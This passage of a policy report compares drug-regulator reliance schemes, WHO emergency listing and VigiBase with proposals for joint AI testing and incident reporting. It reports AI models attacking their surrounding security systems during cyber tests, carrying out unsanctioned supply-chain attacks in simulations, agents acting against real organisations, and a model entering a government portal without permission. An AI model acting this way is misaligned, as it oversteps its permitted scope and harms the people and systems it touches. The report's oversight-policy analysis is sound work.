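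How much a partner participates depends on when it receives the application. In a type A review, the company applies to the partner at about the same time as to the FDA. In type B, it applies to the partner more than 30 days later. Partners attend the FDA's review meetings in both cases. In type C, the company usually applies after the FDA has already approved the drug, so the partner receives information but misses the meetings. Skerritt and colleagues report that type C is the most common overall. In Switzerland in 2025, however, 11 of 15 Orbis approvals were type A.

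By September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 applications through Orbis, and at least one partner had also approved 88 of them. Most were for new uses of existing drugs. The FDA reported another 19 approvals in 2025, only three of them for new products. A typical application involves few of the partners. The median was three countries in FDA figures from 2023.

Smaller agencies can draw on specialists they could not employ themselves. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer centre until 2025, said in an interview published by the FDA that the agency's reviewers specialise in particular cancers, as doctors at university hospitals do, and that smaller agencies lack this expertise. The disadvantage is that the scheme depends on one agency. The FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* rules out further partners for now, and the FDA's cancer centre cannot extend the scheme to other diseases.

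Regulators that review a drug together don't always reach the same decision. In the first Orbis review, Canada approved a slightly different use than Australia and the United States did. Pazdur has attributed such differences to an "inherent degree of subjectivity" in drug reviews, according to Citeline's *New Oncologics Overwhelmingly Approved In US Before EU*. He said that the more problems an application has, the more likely agencies are to disagree. A government that sees a split decision can therefore infer that the evidence was probably less clear than an approval alone would suggest.

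### The African schemes

Access and Orbis mainly serve countries that could review medicines by themselves, whereas African regulators share work partly because many of them could not. One such group, ZAZIBONA, began in 2013 and is named after its first four members, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. Assessors from one country write the first review, colleagues from another check it, then the whole group discusses it and makes a recommendation. Each country still decides whether to register the medicine.

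All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) now take part. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Sithole, Mahlangu et al., 2022) distinguishes active members, which have the staff to assess dossiers, from non-active members, which can use the results. By February 2024 there were nine active members, and the group had assessed over 350 products in 44 sessions (SADC, 2024). A company can make a single submission for all nine.

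At one session in Botswana in 2018, assessors discussed nine new products, recommended four and rejected none, according to NEPAD's *ZAZIBONA recommends 4 new products for registration*. The other five presumably had to wait for the companies to answer questions. The assessors also considered 21 sets of additional data, so the group seems to spend much of its time following up earlier applications.

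A joint recommendation is useful only if national regulators act on it. In February, South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2026), announced a reliance pathway for ZAZIBONA assessments, more than twelve years after the scheme began. The East African Community, where Tanzania's regulator has coordinated joint reviews and Uganda's has led factory inspections, has had a similar problem. After a joint recommendation, the company has to apply and pay separately in each country, and it may skip the smallest markets.

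The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum, which WHO set up in 2006, brings regulators and ethics committees together at an earlier stage, to review plans for clinical trials. These included trials of Ebola vaccines during the West African epidemic. Its members decide whether a trial may start, before anyone knows whether the vaccine works.

The African Medicines Agency is meant to connect these efforts across the continent. Its treaty came into force in November 2021, and its headquarters are in Kigali. It will coordinate joint reviews of selected products, but national authorities will still decide what to register. In an account of Europe's support for the agency, Emer Cooke, the head of the European Medicines Agency, reports that the two agencies' boards first met in June 2025. The African agency concluded a framework agreement with WHO in May 2026 and held its first Agency Week in October,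 by which time it had seven technical committees. It is too new to have a record of joint reviews to assess.

### Joint tests by the network of AI institutes

The international network of AI institutes has run at least three joint exercises. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

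American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. The network described the exercise as a pilot to find out what makes joint testing difficult.

Singapore led the second exercise, which the network carried out in time for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The institutes tested the safeguards of two models with public weights in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, as well as attempts to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. Both people and another AI model judged the answers.

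The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so institutes that use an AI judge to save money still need native speakers to check its results. The report also recommended adapting prompts to the local culture instead of translating them word for word. For example, a prompt about tax fraud may make little sense if it refers to a form that exists only in America. These lessons would be useful to a ministry in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur, but the scores apply only to two models that newer ones have since surpassed.

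In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents, which can use software and carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants took their tasks from public benchmarks and used both open and closed models. They said they mainly wanted to understand how to run such tests, and that the models' results mattered less. The reports on the second and third exercises do not list the American institute among the participants.

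### The joint British and American tests

The British and American institutes came closer to a joint review in their two joint reports of late 2024, because they tested the models before release. But each used its own tests.

Their results for OpenAI's o1 model show why it helps to have two testers, since o1 outperformed the best earlier model in one institute's tests but not in the other's. The American institute gave o1 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 45% of them, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. On those it graded as apprentice level, o1 solved 36% and the best earlier model solved 46%.

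Both results could be right, since the tasks were different. But an official who saw only the American figures might have concluded that o1 made cyberattacks easier, and one who saw only the British figures might have concluded the opposite. The joint report gave both sets of figures without fully explaining why they differed. Under the Access procedure, reviewers would have had 25 days to discuss such a difference before anyone wrote to the company.

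The institutes published both reports after the companies had released the models, and neither recommended for or against release. No government appears to have announced a decision based on these tests or on the network's exercises. Developers may have voluntarily changed their models or safeguards in response, and some officials may have used the results privately.

### What a joint review of an AI model would require

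AI institutes could copy most of the Access procedure. Governments that want to buy the same model could ask the supplier for the same version and the same documents. Singapore's institute could test the model in different languages, Britain's could test its resistance to attack, and each government could check it against its own rules. They would then send the supplier one list of questions and decide separately. The supplier would have less work than if every government ran its own review.

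Peer review would be harder for AI evaluations than it is for medicines. A drug company sends each regulator the same evidence, so if a Swiss reviewer overlooks a liver problem in a trial, an Australian colleague can still find it in the dossier. But if an AI institute gives a model poor tools and the model's attack fails, a colleague who reads the records can't tell whether it would have succeeded with better tools.

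A group that assigned each subject to only one institute would therefore save work but miss disagreements like those the o1 tests revealed. A sensible compromise would be for a second institute to repeat perhaps a tenth of the tasks with its own test harness. If the results differed widely, the two institutes would investigate before the group relied on either set. This would take much less work than testing everything twice.

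Joint AI testing would also need a much shorter timetable. Access takes 120 days (about 17 weeks) to send its first questions, while the leading AI model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. AI institutes can run automated tests in days, so a first joint report within a month seems possible if they agree on the tests and the division of work beforehand. Negotiating these separately for each model would probably take longer than the testing.

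Copying Orbis for AI testing would be risky, because Orbis depends on the FDA's willingness to share. The American centre could play the FDA's role in AI, but in September 2026 the US government asked two developers to withhold their newest models from Britain until it had tested them. A group of middle-sized countries, like Access, would depend less on one leader, but it would still need developers' permission to test closed models before release.

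The simplest next step would therefore be to repeat the second network exercise with an open model that some members' ministries are about to adopt, and to finish before the ministries sign the contracts. Kenya and Singapore could then reach different decisions from the same results and each publish its reasons.

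## Emergency decisions: the WHO listing of COVID-19 vaccines

Even a fast joint review takes months, and in an epidemic people die while regulators wait for final trial results. WHO therefore has a separate procedure, the Emergency Use Listing, for products that are still in development. After WHO listed one COVID-19 vaccine in February 2021, about a hundred countries cleared it within 15 days. An emergency involving an AI model could be just as urgent, but governments would more often need to restrict the model than to speed up access to it.

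### What an emergency listing requires

WHO uses emergency use listing mainly in international public health emergencies. According to WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022), the disease must be serious and able to cause an epidemic, and existing products must have failed to stop it. The manufacturer must follow good manufacturing practice and have the remaining trials under way. It must also promise to apply for prequalification once a regulator has licensed the vaccine or medicine, because prequalification is only for licensed products. WHO may consider a product that does not meet some of these conditions if the manufacturer can justify the exception.

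WHO accepts less certainty than usual because the disease is dangerous and there is little else to use against it. For a vaccine, it wants human data on the dose, early safety and the immune response, and evidence that the factory makes consistent batches. WHO welcomes early results on whether the vaccine prevents disease but does not require them. Without them, it can treat the immune response as a stand-in for protection if trials are under way to check this. It can also list vaccines that need storage below −20°C, which it generally refuses to prequalify.

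WHO's workload depends on who has already reviewed the vaccine. If a stringent authority has authorised it for emergency use and shares its reports, and the manufacturer already makes a prequalified vaccine, WHO mostly reads those reports and considers practical matters such as storage. If the manufacturer has no prequalified vaccine, WHO reviews the whole application and inspects the factory. The first review usually takes three months, or one month during an emergency. An advisory group then usually makes its recommendation within five working days.

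A listing generally lasts 12 months. WHO can extend it, or withdraw it early if new data change the balance of benefit and risk. Each country still decides whether to use the product.

Before the review starts, the manufacturer signs a letter that lets WHO share its findings with national regulators and UN agencies, provided that trade secrets are protected. WHO also reserves the right to give full reports to the authorities of any interested member state. The collaborative registration procedure instead requires the company to name each regulator that may see the reports, which would waste time in an emergency.

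### How quickly countries acted

WHO listed eleven COVID-19 vaccines between December 2020 and March 2022 (Ostad Ali Dehaghi, Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, *Strengthening Vaccine Regulation*, 2025). The best figures on how countries used a listing are for the AstraZeneca vaccine, including the version made by the Serum Institute of India. It was the first vaccine available through COVAX, the scheme in which WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and others bought and distributed doses.

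Of the 145 countries and territories that wanted vaccines from COVAX, 101 cleared this vaccine within 15 days of its listing. Sixty-three approved it two to seven days after the listing, and 28 of the 101 required only an import permit. Another 21 had a fast route but had not finished the process, and 23 had neither approved the vaccine nor used a fast route. The first COVAX shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, nine days after the listing.

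Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues describe three routes to approving COVID-19 vaccines. Some countries accepted a WHO listing or a stringent authority's decision and issued an import permit, which was close to recognition and typically took 1 to 5 days. Others relied on foreign assessments but made their own regulatory decision, which took 5 to 30 days. A third group, which included 34 European countries, did their own assessments or shared a regional one.

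Countries with more mature regulators tended to be slower to approve this vaccine (the rank correlation was 0.51), probably because many of them reviewed the evidence themselves. But the ranking puts countries that never approved it in last place, and some rich countries may have preferred another vaccine. The authors all work for WHO or national regulators, and some of their data came from the regulators.

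Many regulators never received an application from the manufacturer. WHO gave them the data and assessment reports instead, under confidentiality agreements. Regulators also had to approve changes made after the first approval. By February 2022, 142 countries and territories had issued 1,485 clearances for the AstraZeneca vaccine, or about ten each, including those for later changes. There were many changes because eight sites made the active substance and twelve made the finished vaccine.

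COVAX made the listing much more valuable because it normally bought only vaccines that WHO had listed or prequalified. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits over side effects, so governments had to agree to cover such claims before they received doses. A regulator could therefore approve a vaccine in a week and still have to wait for another ministry to sign the indemnity. For 92 poorer economies, COVAX set up a fund, partly financed by a levy of ten US cents a dose, that compensated people with serious side effects without requiring them to prove fault. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues recommend settling how to handle liability as part of emergency planning.

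### Covaxin and Sputnik V

WHO listed Covaxin, made by the Indian company Bharat Biotech, in November 2021. Its inspectors visited the company's plant on 14–22 March 2022 and found shortcomings in manufacturing practice. On 2 April, WHO confirmed that supply through UN agencies had stopped and advised countries using the vaccine to "take action as appropriate" (WHO, *Suspension of supply of COVID-19 vaccine (COVAXIN®)*, 2022). According to Rediff (2022), WHO also said its data showed that the vaccine was effective and raised no safety concern.

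This advice was of little use to a health ministry that already had doses of Covaxin. WHO did not give a specific answer when The Wire Science asked what was wrong, so a ministry could not tell whether the problem affected its doses.

This was also the first time WHO had inspected the plant for Covaxin, about four months after the listing. The 2022 rules do not require a new inspection when a company already makes prequalified vaccines, as Bharat Biotech did, so WHO may have relied on earlier visits. Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, had raised manufacturing problems with Covaxin in 2021, when the company wanted to export it there. Even if these were different problems, they were a reason to inspect the plant sooner.

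Sputnik V, from Russia's Gamaleya institute, never received a listing. In 2021, WHO inspectors reported problems at one of the plants that filled the vials, and the review was still incomplete when the emergency ended. WHO's *Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* states that the agency no longer accepts new applications for COVID-19 products. Around 70 countries authorised Sputnik V anyway, according to its Russian backers. Countries were free to do so without a listing, and many could not get enough of any other vaccine. The missing listing left them without WHO's review of the factories and data, but it does not prove that the vaccine was unsafe or ineffective.

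In April 2021 Anvisa, Brazil's medicines regulator, refused a request from Brazilian states to import Sputnik V. A Supreme Court judge had given Anvisa until the end of the month to decide, and it lacked much of the evidence it wanted. The vaccine uses a cold virus that should be unable to multiply in the body, but Anvisa's staff concluded from the manufacturer's documents that some batches might contain virus that could multiply. The makers denied this, and Anvisa had not tested the vials itself. In June it allowed small imports under strict conditions. Argentina had authorised the vaccine in December 2020 on its own regulator's advice. PAHO treated both regulators as regional reference authorities, so a smaller neighbour could have cited a trusted authority for either decision.

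### What was ready before the pandemic

WHO had created an earlier version of the procedure during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. It received two applications for Ebola vaccines and listed neither. Regulators and developers asked for a simpler procedure, and WHO published the new version in January 2020, the month it declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

WHO listed a polio vaccine for emergency use in November 2020, about seven weeks before its first COVID-19 listing, so its staff had recently practised the whole procedure. Indonesia's regulator had to authorise the polio vaccine for emergency use before WHO could list it, according to *Novel Oral Polio Vaccine Type 2 Use for Polio Outbreak Response*. Without a listing, countries would have waited until at least 2023 for the vaccine.

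Under the procedure, WHO does as much work as possible before an emergency. It recruits experts and checks their conflicts of interest, agrees with regulators to exchange reports, and starts reviewing products while trials continue. When an emergency begins, the advisory group should ideally only need to read an existing report and the latest data.

Many countries were less prepared. It was April 2021 before India issued guidance on accepting vaccines that WHO had listed or that American, European, British or Japanese regulators had authorised (*A scoping review of authorisation pathway for COVID-19 vaccines among selected countries*). Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues also concluded that international bodies should get to know national decision-makers before an emergency, because it is hard to do so during one.

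### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to independent results

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level as the ability either to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to let government agencies test the model.

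| Date in 2026 | Event | What any government could read | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out the critical level | A short warning without detailed results | 27 days before |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the level | A summary of its tests and safeguards | 2 days before |
| 3 September | Release begins | OpenAI's full safety report | Same day |
| 28 September | Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its results | Independent findings | 25 days after |

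The August warning gave governments the most time. Even without test results, a government could have used the 27 days to find out which of its services would switch to a new OpenAI model automatically, ask suppliers to stay on the old version, and tell hospitals to install software updates faster.

The September confirmation was more informative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first. But two days were too few for a government to assess these claims. Even countries that already had a procedure for relying on foreign vaccine assessments needed at least five days.

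A government deciding on release day would also have had mainly OpenAI's own account of whether Astra stays within its instructions. OpenAI had tested whether its models, when given very hard cyber tasks, would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never tried. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

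The British institute, AISI, found the opposite trend in a different test. In its simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The tasks differed, as they did in the joint tests of o1, but someone who had read only OpenAI's figures would have been too confident about giving Astra access to a ministry's software. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

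Forkast, a trade publication, had reported some of the British findings, on simulated supply-chain attacks, by about 7 September, before the institute published its own post. Since the institute had tested Astra before release, it could perhaps have sent other governments a confidential summary on release day, saving them up to 25 days.

### Restricting a model quickly

A vaccine listing lets governments act on incomplete evidence that a product helps, but in an AI emergency they may have to act on incomplete evidence that one is dangerous. People can die waiting for a vaccine, whereas most ministries can keep using last year's model for another month with little harm. Ministries should therefore take their time adopting a new model, but act quickly to limit one they already use if it may be dangerous.

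Security teams are the exception, because they may need a new model urgently to find flaws before attackers do. For them, a powerful cyber model is more like a vaccine, and a government might reasonably speed up their access while withholding the same model from other offices, such as its tax office.

A restriction can take effect within hours. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

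A foreign ministry that used Fable 5 therefore lost access to it overnight, for almost three weeks. It had no say in the decision and, like the countries using Covaxin, could not judge how serious the problem was. Unlike the countries with Covaxin in stock, it could not keep using the model at its own risk, because others controlled the computers it ran on.

### What an AI version would need

A government should decide beforehand which events will trigger a restriction and what to switch off when they occur. A statement like the one OpenAI made on 7 August could be enough to stop automatic upgrades. If an institute reported that a model attacks systems outside its task, the government could remove the model's permission to install software or edit records, but still let staff use it to draft letters. Acting on a false warning would leave clerks with a backlog, while ignoring a correct one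 might result in the loss of the records.

The restriction should have an end date, as an emergency listing does, because officials may otherwise leave it in place to avoid blame. Twelve months would be far too long. After perhaps 14 days, the government would have to lift the restriction, narrow it, or publish its reasons for renewing it. If the evaluators had not reported by then, the safest compromise would be to restore ordinary use but keep the riskiest permissions off.

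A developer's consent to share an institute's reports should also cover draft findings, as WHO's letter to manufacturers does. The institute can then send an urgent warning before its full report is ready. The warning could fit on a page and should recommend which functions to turn off. If it leaves out the details of the working attack, a government that receives it can also pass it to hospitals, banks and power companies, which attackers abroad might target with the same model. A small government should not rush to reproduce the dangerous test. Even the British institute had an incident this year in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test (AISI).

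Contracts would need to cover liability too. Governments promised to protect vaccine makers from claims in order to get doses. For AI, a ministry needs the right to suspend a service after a credible warning without paying damages to the supplier. It also needs a substitute that it has already tried, in case the developer or its government turns off the model first.

A small government could do most of this now, and WHO's experience suggests that the preparation matters more than the form of the listing. The missing part is an institute with a duty to send the warning. Britain's institute could start with a list of contacts and an annual drill. In the drill, it would send each government an invented finding on a Friday afternoon and count how many had restricted the model by Monday.

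## Shared databases of harm after release

Trials before approval rarely include more than a few thousand people, so a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000 will probably appear only after the medicine goes on sale. A small country may never have enough cases to notice it. Countries therefore pool their reports of suspected side effects in VigiBase, a WHO database run from Uppsala in Sweden. A regulator that relied on a foreign review can use the database to learn about harms that the foreign reviewers could not have seen, and can add its own reports.

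### From a clinic to VigiBase

Suppose a nurse in Belize sees a patient with a severe rash a week after he started a new malaria tablet. She reports it to the national pharmacovigilance centre, which monitors the safety of medicines on sale, without having to prove that the tablet caused it. Patients and drug companies can report too, according to *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*. Her report gives the patient's age and sex, the dates, the outcome, and every medicine he was taking, and marks the ones she suspects.

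The national centre checks the report and passes it to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the foundation that keeps VigiBase for WHO. Uppsala's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* says members should send their reports at least quarterly, in a compatible electronic format. In return, they can search the whole database, use Uppsala's software, and hear early about possible problems. All reports use the same two dictionaries, MedDRA for reactions and WHODrug for products, so a computer can match the Belizean rash with one in Brazil even if the same tablet has another brand name there.

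The programme began in 1968, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre now counts more than 180 member countries and regions. Belize became a full member in June 2026, six years after joining as an associate, according to PAHO's *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026).

VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, or 39.5 million without duplicates, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). When reports on COVID-19 vaccines are excluded, 43.7% came from the Americas, 26.7% from Europe, 21.1% from the Western Pacific, 4.1% from South-East Asia, 2.9% from the Eastern Mediterranean and 1.6% from Africa.

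Roughly one person in seven lives in WHO's African region, so the region's share of reports is about a ninth of its share of the world's population. Much of the gap is probably due to clinics that have no time to report and national centres with few staff, though Africans also take fewer medicines than Americans. If a side effect depends on something more common in Africa, such as malnutrition or a second infection, it could easily go undetected in VigiBase. Many reports are also incomplete. The Uppsala centre scores each report's completeness out of 1, and the median since 2015 is 0.35.

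### How analysts find a signal

Nobody can read 42 million reports, so analysts use statistics to decide which ones to examine first. They are looking for a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new link between a medicine and a harm and is strong enough to justify checking. The Uppsala centre's measure, the information component, compares the number of reports that mention both a drug and a reaction with the number to expect if the two had nothing to do with each other:

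information component = log<sub>2</sub>((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

expected = reports on the drug × reports of the reaction / all reports

Suppose a database has 1,000,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a certain drug and 5,000 concern liver failure. If the two are unrelated, about 1,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 5 reports should mention both. If 20 do, the information component is log<sub>2</sub>(20.5 / 5.5), or about 1.9. A value of 0 means the observed count equals the expected count, and each additional point doubles the ratio between them, so 1.9 means a ratio of a little under four.

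The added halves stop very small numbers from causing alarm. If analysts expect 0.01 reports and receive one, the plain ratio is 100, but adding the halves reduces it to about 3. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011) set out the method in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*. They wanted a measure that reflected the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance. Analysts also calculate a lower limit for the value and normally pay attention only if that limit is above 0. With the formula in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, the limit is about 1.15 for the 20 liver reports, so they would count, and about −2.2 for the single report.

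VigiBase records reports but not how many people took the drug, so the 20 cases could come from 10,000 people or ten million. The drug may also be a treatment for people whose livers were already failing. A value of 1.9 therefore does not mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) warn in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that these measures cannot estimate a risk or establish a cause, and complain that many published studies use them as if they could. Someone with clinical training has to read the cases, check whether the label already mentions the reaction, and look for other explanations.

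A harmful drug can also have a low value. If a newspaper story prompted 3,000 people to report headaches after taking the same drug, its total would rise to 4,000 reports and the expected number of liver cases to about 20. The information component would drop to roughly 0, even though the same 20 people had liver failure.

The method also produces far too many leads. Using a similar measure, Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 1.2 million drug-reaction pairs in VigiBase that exceeded the statistical threshold. Few small regulators could investigate even a thousand of these, so small regulators rely on the Uppsala centre and larger agencies for this work too.

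### The dolutegravir warning from Botswana

In 2016 Botswana became the first African country to make dolutegravir part of its standard first treatment for adults with HIV. The drug was more effective than the older efavirenz and had fewer side effects. Animal studies had found no risk of birth defects, but hardly any data existed on women who were taking it when they conceived.

Botswana was unusually well placed to collect such data. Since 2014 a research partnership with Harvard had been recording births at eight large maternity wards, originally to check whether efavirenz caused birth defects. Zash, Holmes and colleagues describe the system in *Neural-Tube Defects and Antiretroviral Treatment Regimens in Botswana* (2019). Midwives examined every baby, including stillborn ones, and research assistants copied the mother's medicines from her records. If the mother agreed, they photographed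 any abnormality, and a geneticist in Boston assessed the photograph without knowing which medicines the mother had taken.

In May 2018 the researchers reviewed their data to help WHO write its HIV guidelines. Among 426 babies whose mothers were taking dolutegravir at conception, four had neural-tube defects, serious malformations of the brain or spine. The rate was 0.94%, compared with about 0.13% (14 of 11,173) for mothers on other HIV drugs, based on the figures in Moorhouse, Carmona and colleagues (2018), *Southern African HIV Clinicians Society Guidance on the use of dolutegravir*. If dolutegravir carried the same risk as the other drugs, four or more cases would occur by chance about once in 500 such groups. But researchers who watch many drugs and birth defects will sometimes find a coincidence of that size.

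Regulators advised women planning a pregnancy to limit their use of the drug, and Botswana issued similar advice in June. The researchers added ten hospitals, which raised their coverage from about 45% to 72% of the country's births. The health ministry collected data from 22 more facilities, according to *Oral abstracts of the 10th IAS Conference on HIV Science* (2019).

| Data up to | Mothers on dolutegravir at conception | Babies with neural-tube defects | Rate |
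|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 426 | 4 | 0.94% |
| March 2019 | 1,683 | 5 | 0.30% |
| August 2022 | More than 11,000 | No detectable excess | About 0.1% in most years |

The 1,257 births added between May 2018 and March 2019 included one defect, a rate of 0.08%, the same as among mothers without HIV. The overall rate still looked high in 2019 because it included the original four cases.

Zash, Diseko and colleagues (2023) reported the complete results in *Neural Tube Defects and Major External Structural Abnormalities by Antiretroviral Treatment Regimen* and found no detectable increase. The rate had been 0.53% for babies conceived in 2017 and averaged 0.09% afterwards. They could not explain the drop, but suggested chance, low folate in the population in 2017, or an unrecorded difference in the first women to receive the drug. Gill, Khumalo and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening the evidence*,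 found a rate of 0.08% in Eswatini both for 4,902 women on dolutegravir and for women without HIV.

Because of the warning, some women probably stayed on a worse drug to avoid a risk that turned out to be very small or absent. I would still count the system as a success, because the records that prompted the warning were later used to correct it. *Safety of Antiretroviral Exposure During Pregnancy* reports that efavirenz had been under similar suspicion for about ten years before anyone had enough data to clear it.

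Botswana relies partly on its neighbours' reviews of new medicines, yet in this case it supplied evidence that regulators in much richer countries did not have. It could do so because it was among the first countries to use the drug widely and had a count of every birth. VigiBase has no such count. Analysts could have learned very little from four reports of birth defects without knowing that they came from only 426 pregnancies. Botswana had outside help, including a grant from the US National Institutes of Health.

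### Where AI incidents go

Governments began to require reports of serious AI incidents only recently, and the public databases are small. The main channels at the end of 2026 are these:

| Channel | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, authorities in member states |
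| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | The state government |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Events that software finds in news reports | None | Anyone |
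| AI Incident Database | Events that the public submits and editors check | None | Anyone |

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A separate duty will apply to suppliers of high-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants, but the EU has postponed its main rules for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

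California's definition is much narrower. When a developer loses control of a model, for example, the event counts only if someone dies or is injured. The law keeps the reports out of public records, but the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

The public databases have the opposite problem, because anyone can read them but nobody has to contribute. They depend mostly on journalists, so they are probably better at recording a chatbot scandal in California than a wrongly refused benefit in rural Kenya. This bias may be worse than VigiBase's, because a patient usually knows he has a rash, whereas someone whose application fails may never learn that an AI model read it.

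### Twelve weeks before Australia was told

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model entered an Australian government web portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Those 84 days include two delays. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to find out, depending on which day in August it did so, and no reporting rule would have shortened that delay. The news then took between 10 and 40 days to reach the government. With a five-day deadline, the government would have known by 5 September at the latest, and perhaps a month earlier. It could have used the extra time to fix the weakness, check whether anyone else had used it, and look for it on other government websites.

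None of the channels in the table would have guaranteed this. California's law probably would not have covered the incident, since there is no sign that it injured anyone. The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the report would have gone to EU regulators, who have no duty to notify the Australian government. The public databases could have recorded the incident only after somebody made it public.

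A drug company usually has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction to the regulator in each country where it is licensed to sell the medicine. Copying this rule for AI would leave out countries that had never bought or approved the model. A closer precedent is the convention that governments adopted after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. It requires a country that has a nuclear accident to promptly notify other countries that the radiation could reach.

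### What an AI version would need

AI incident reports have no equivalent of MedDRA. The same event may be filed as misuse in one database and as a malfunction in another, so nobody can add up their figures. The OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025, and governments could adopt it now and revise the categories later if necessary. Reports should also state which tools the model could use and, for the same reasons as in evaluations, the dated model version.

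Even with common terms, VigiBase's statistics would not yet work for AI, because there are too few reports. Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, of which 50 involve one model and 20 are leaks of personal records. Analysts would expect one leak by that model. If they found four, the information component would be about 1.6, but its lower limit would be slightly below 0, so the usual rule would not flag the leaks even though there were four times as many as expected. A shared database would need tens of thousands of reports for this kind of screening to be useful.

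Counts of use would help more, and AI developers could provide better ones than drug companies can. A drug company knows how many packs it has sold but not who took the tablets. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count the conversations in each country and how often the model used a particular tool. If two models each gave dangerous medical advice 20 times, a ministry would want to know that one had answered 10,000 medical questions and the other two million. Developers may regard these figures as commercial secrets, but they could report them in broad bands. Nobody has a full count for models that anyone can download.

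A government needs to hear about an event like the Medicare one after a single case, so statistics are of little use for it. Governments should treat urgent alerts and the shared database as separate projects. For alerts, developers need to be under a duty to tell the affected country within days, that country needs a contact who answers, and there must be a promise that early reports will not be treated as an admission of fault. Even without new duties on developers, the AI Office and California could help by agreeing to forward any report that concerns another country, where their laws allow.

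A shared database is the part of the medicines model that best suits governments without AI testers, because they can contribute to it. A health ministry that gives nurses a chatbot could log every question and the model version, and have doctors mark a random sample of answers without knowing which version produced them. With a few thousand marked answers, the ministry could tell other countries how often the chatbot was wrong in real clinics. An AI institute cannot learn this in a laboratory, so it would have good reason to share its own reports in exchange.

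## What reliance has done to approval times and to the quality of decisions

Reliance usually shortens a regulator's review, sometimes by several months. It often does less to shorten the wait before the company applies, which can be longer than the review. There is much less evidence on whether reliance makes decisions better or worse.

### The wait before a company applies

After one country approves a medicine, patients elsewhere wait for the company to apply to the regulator there, for that regulator to decide, and for somebody to pay for the medicine and deliver it.

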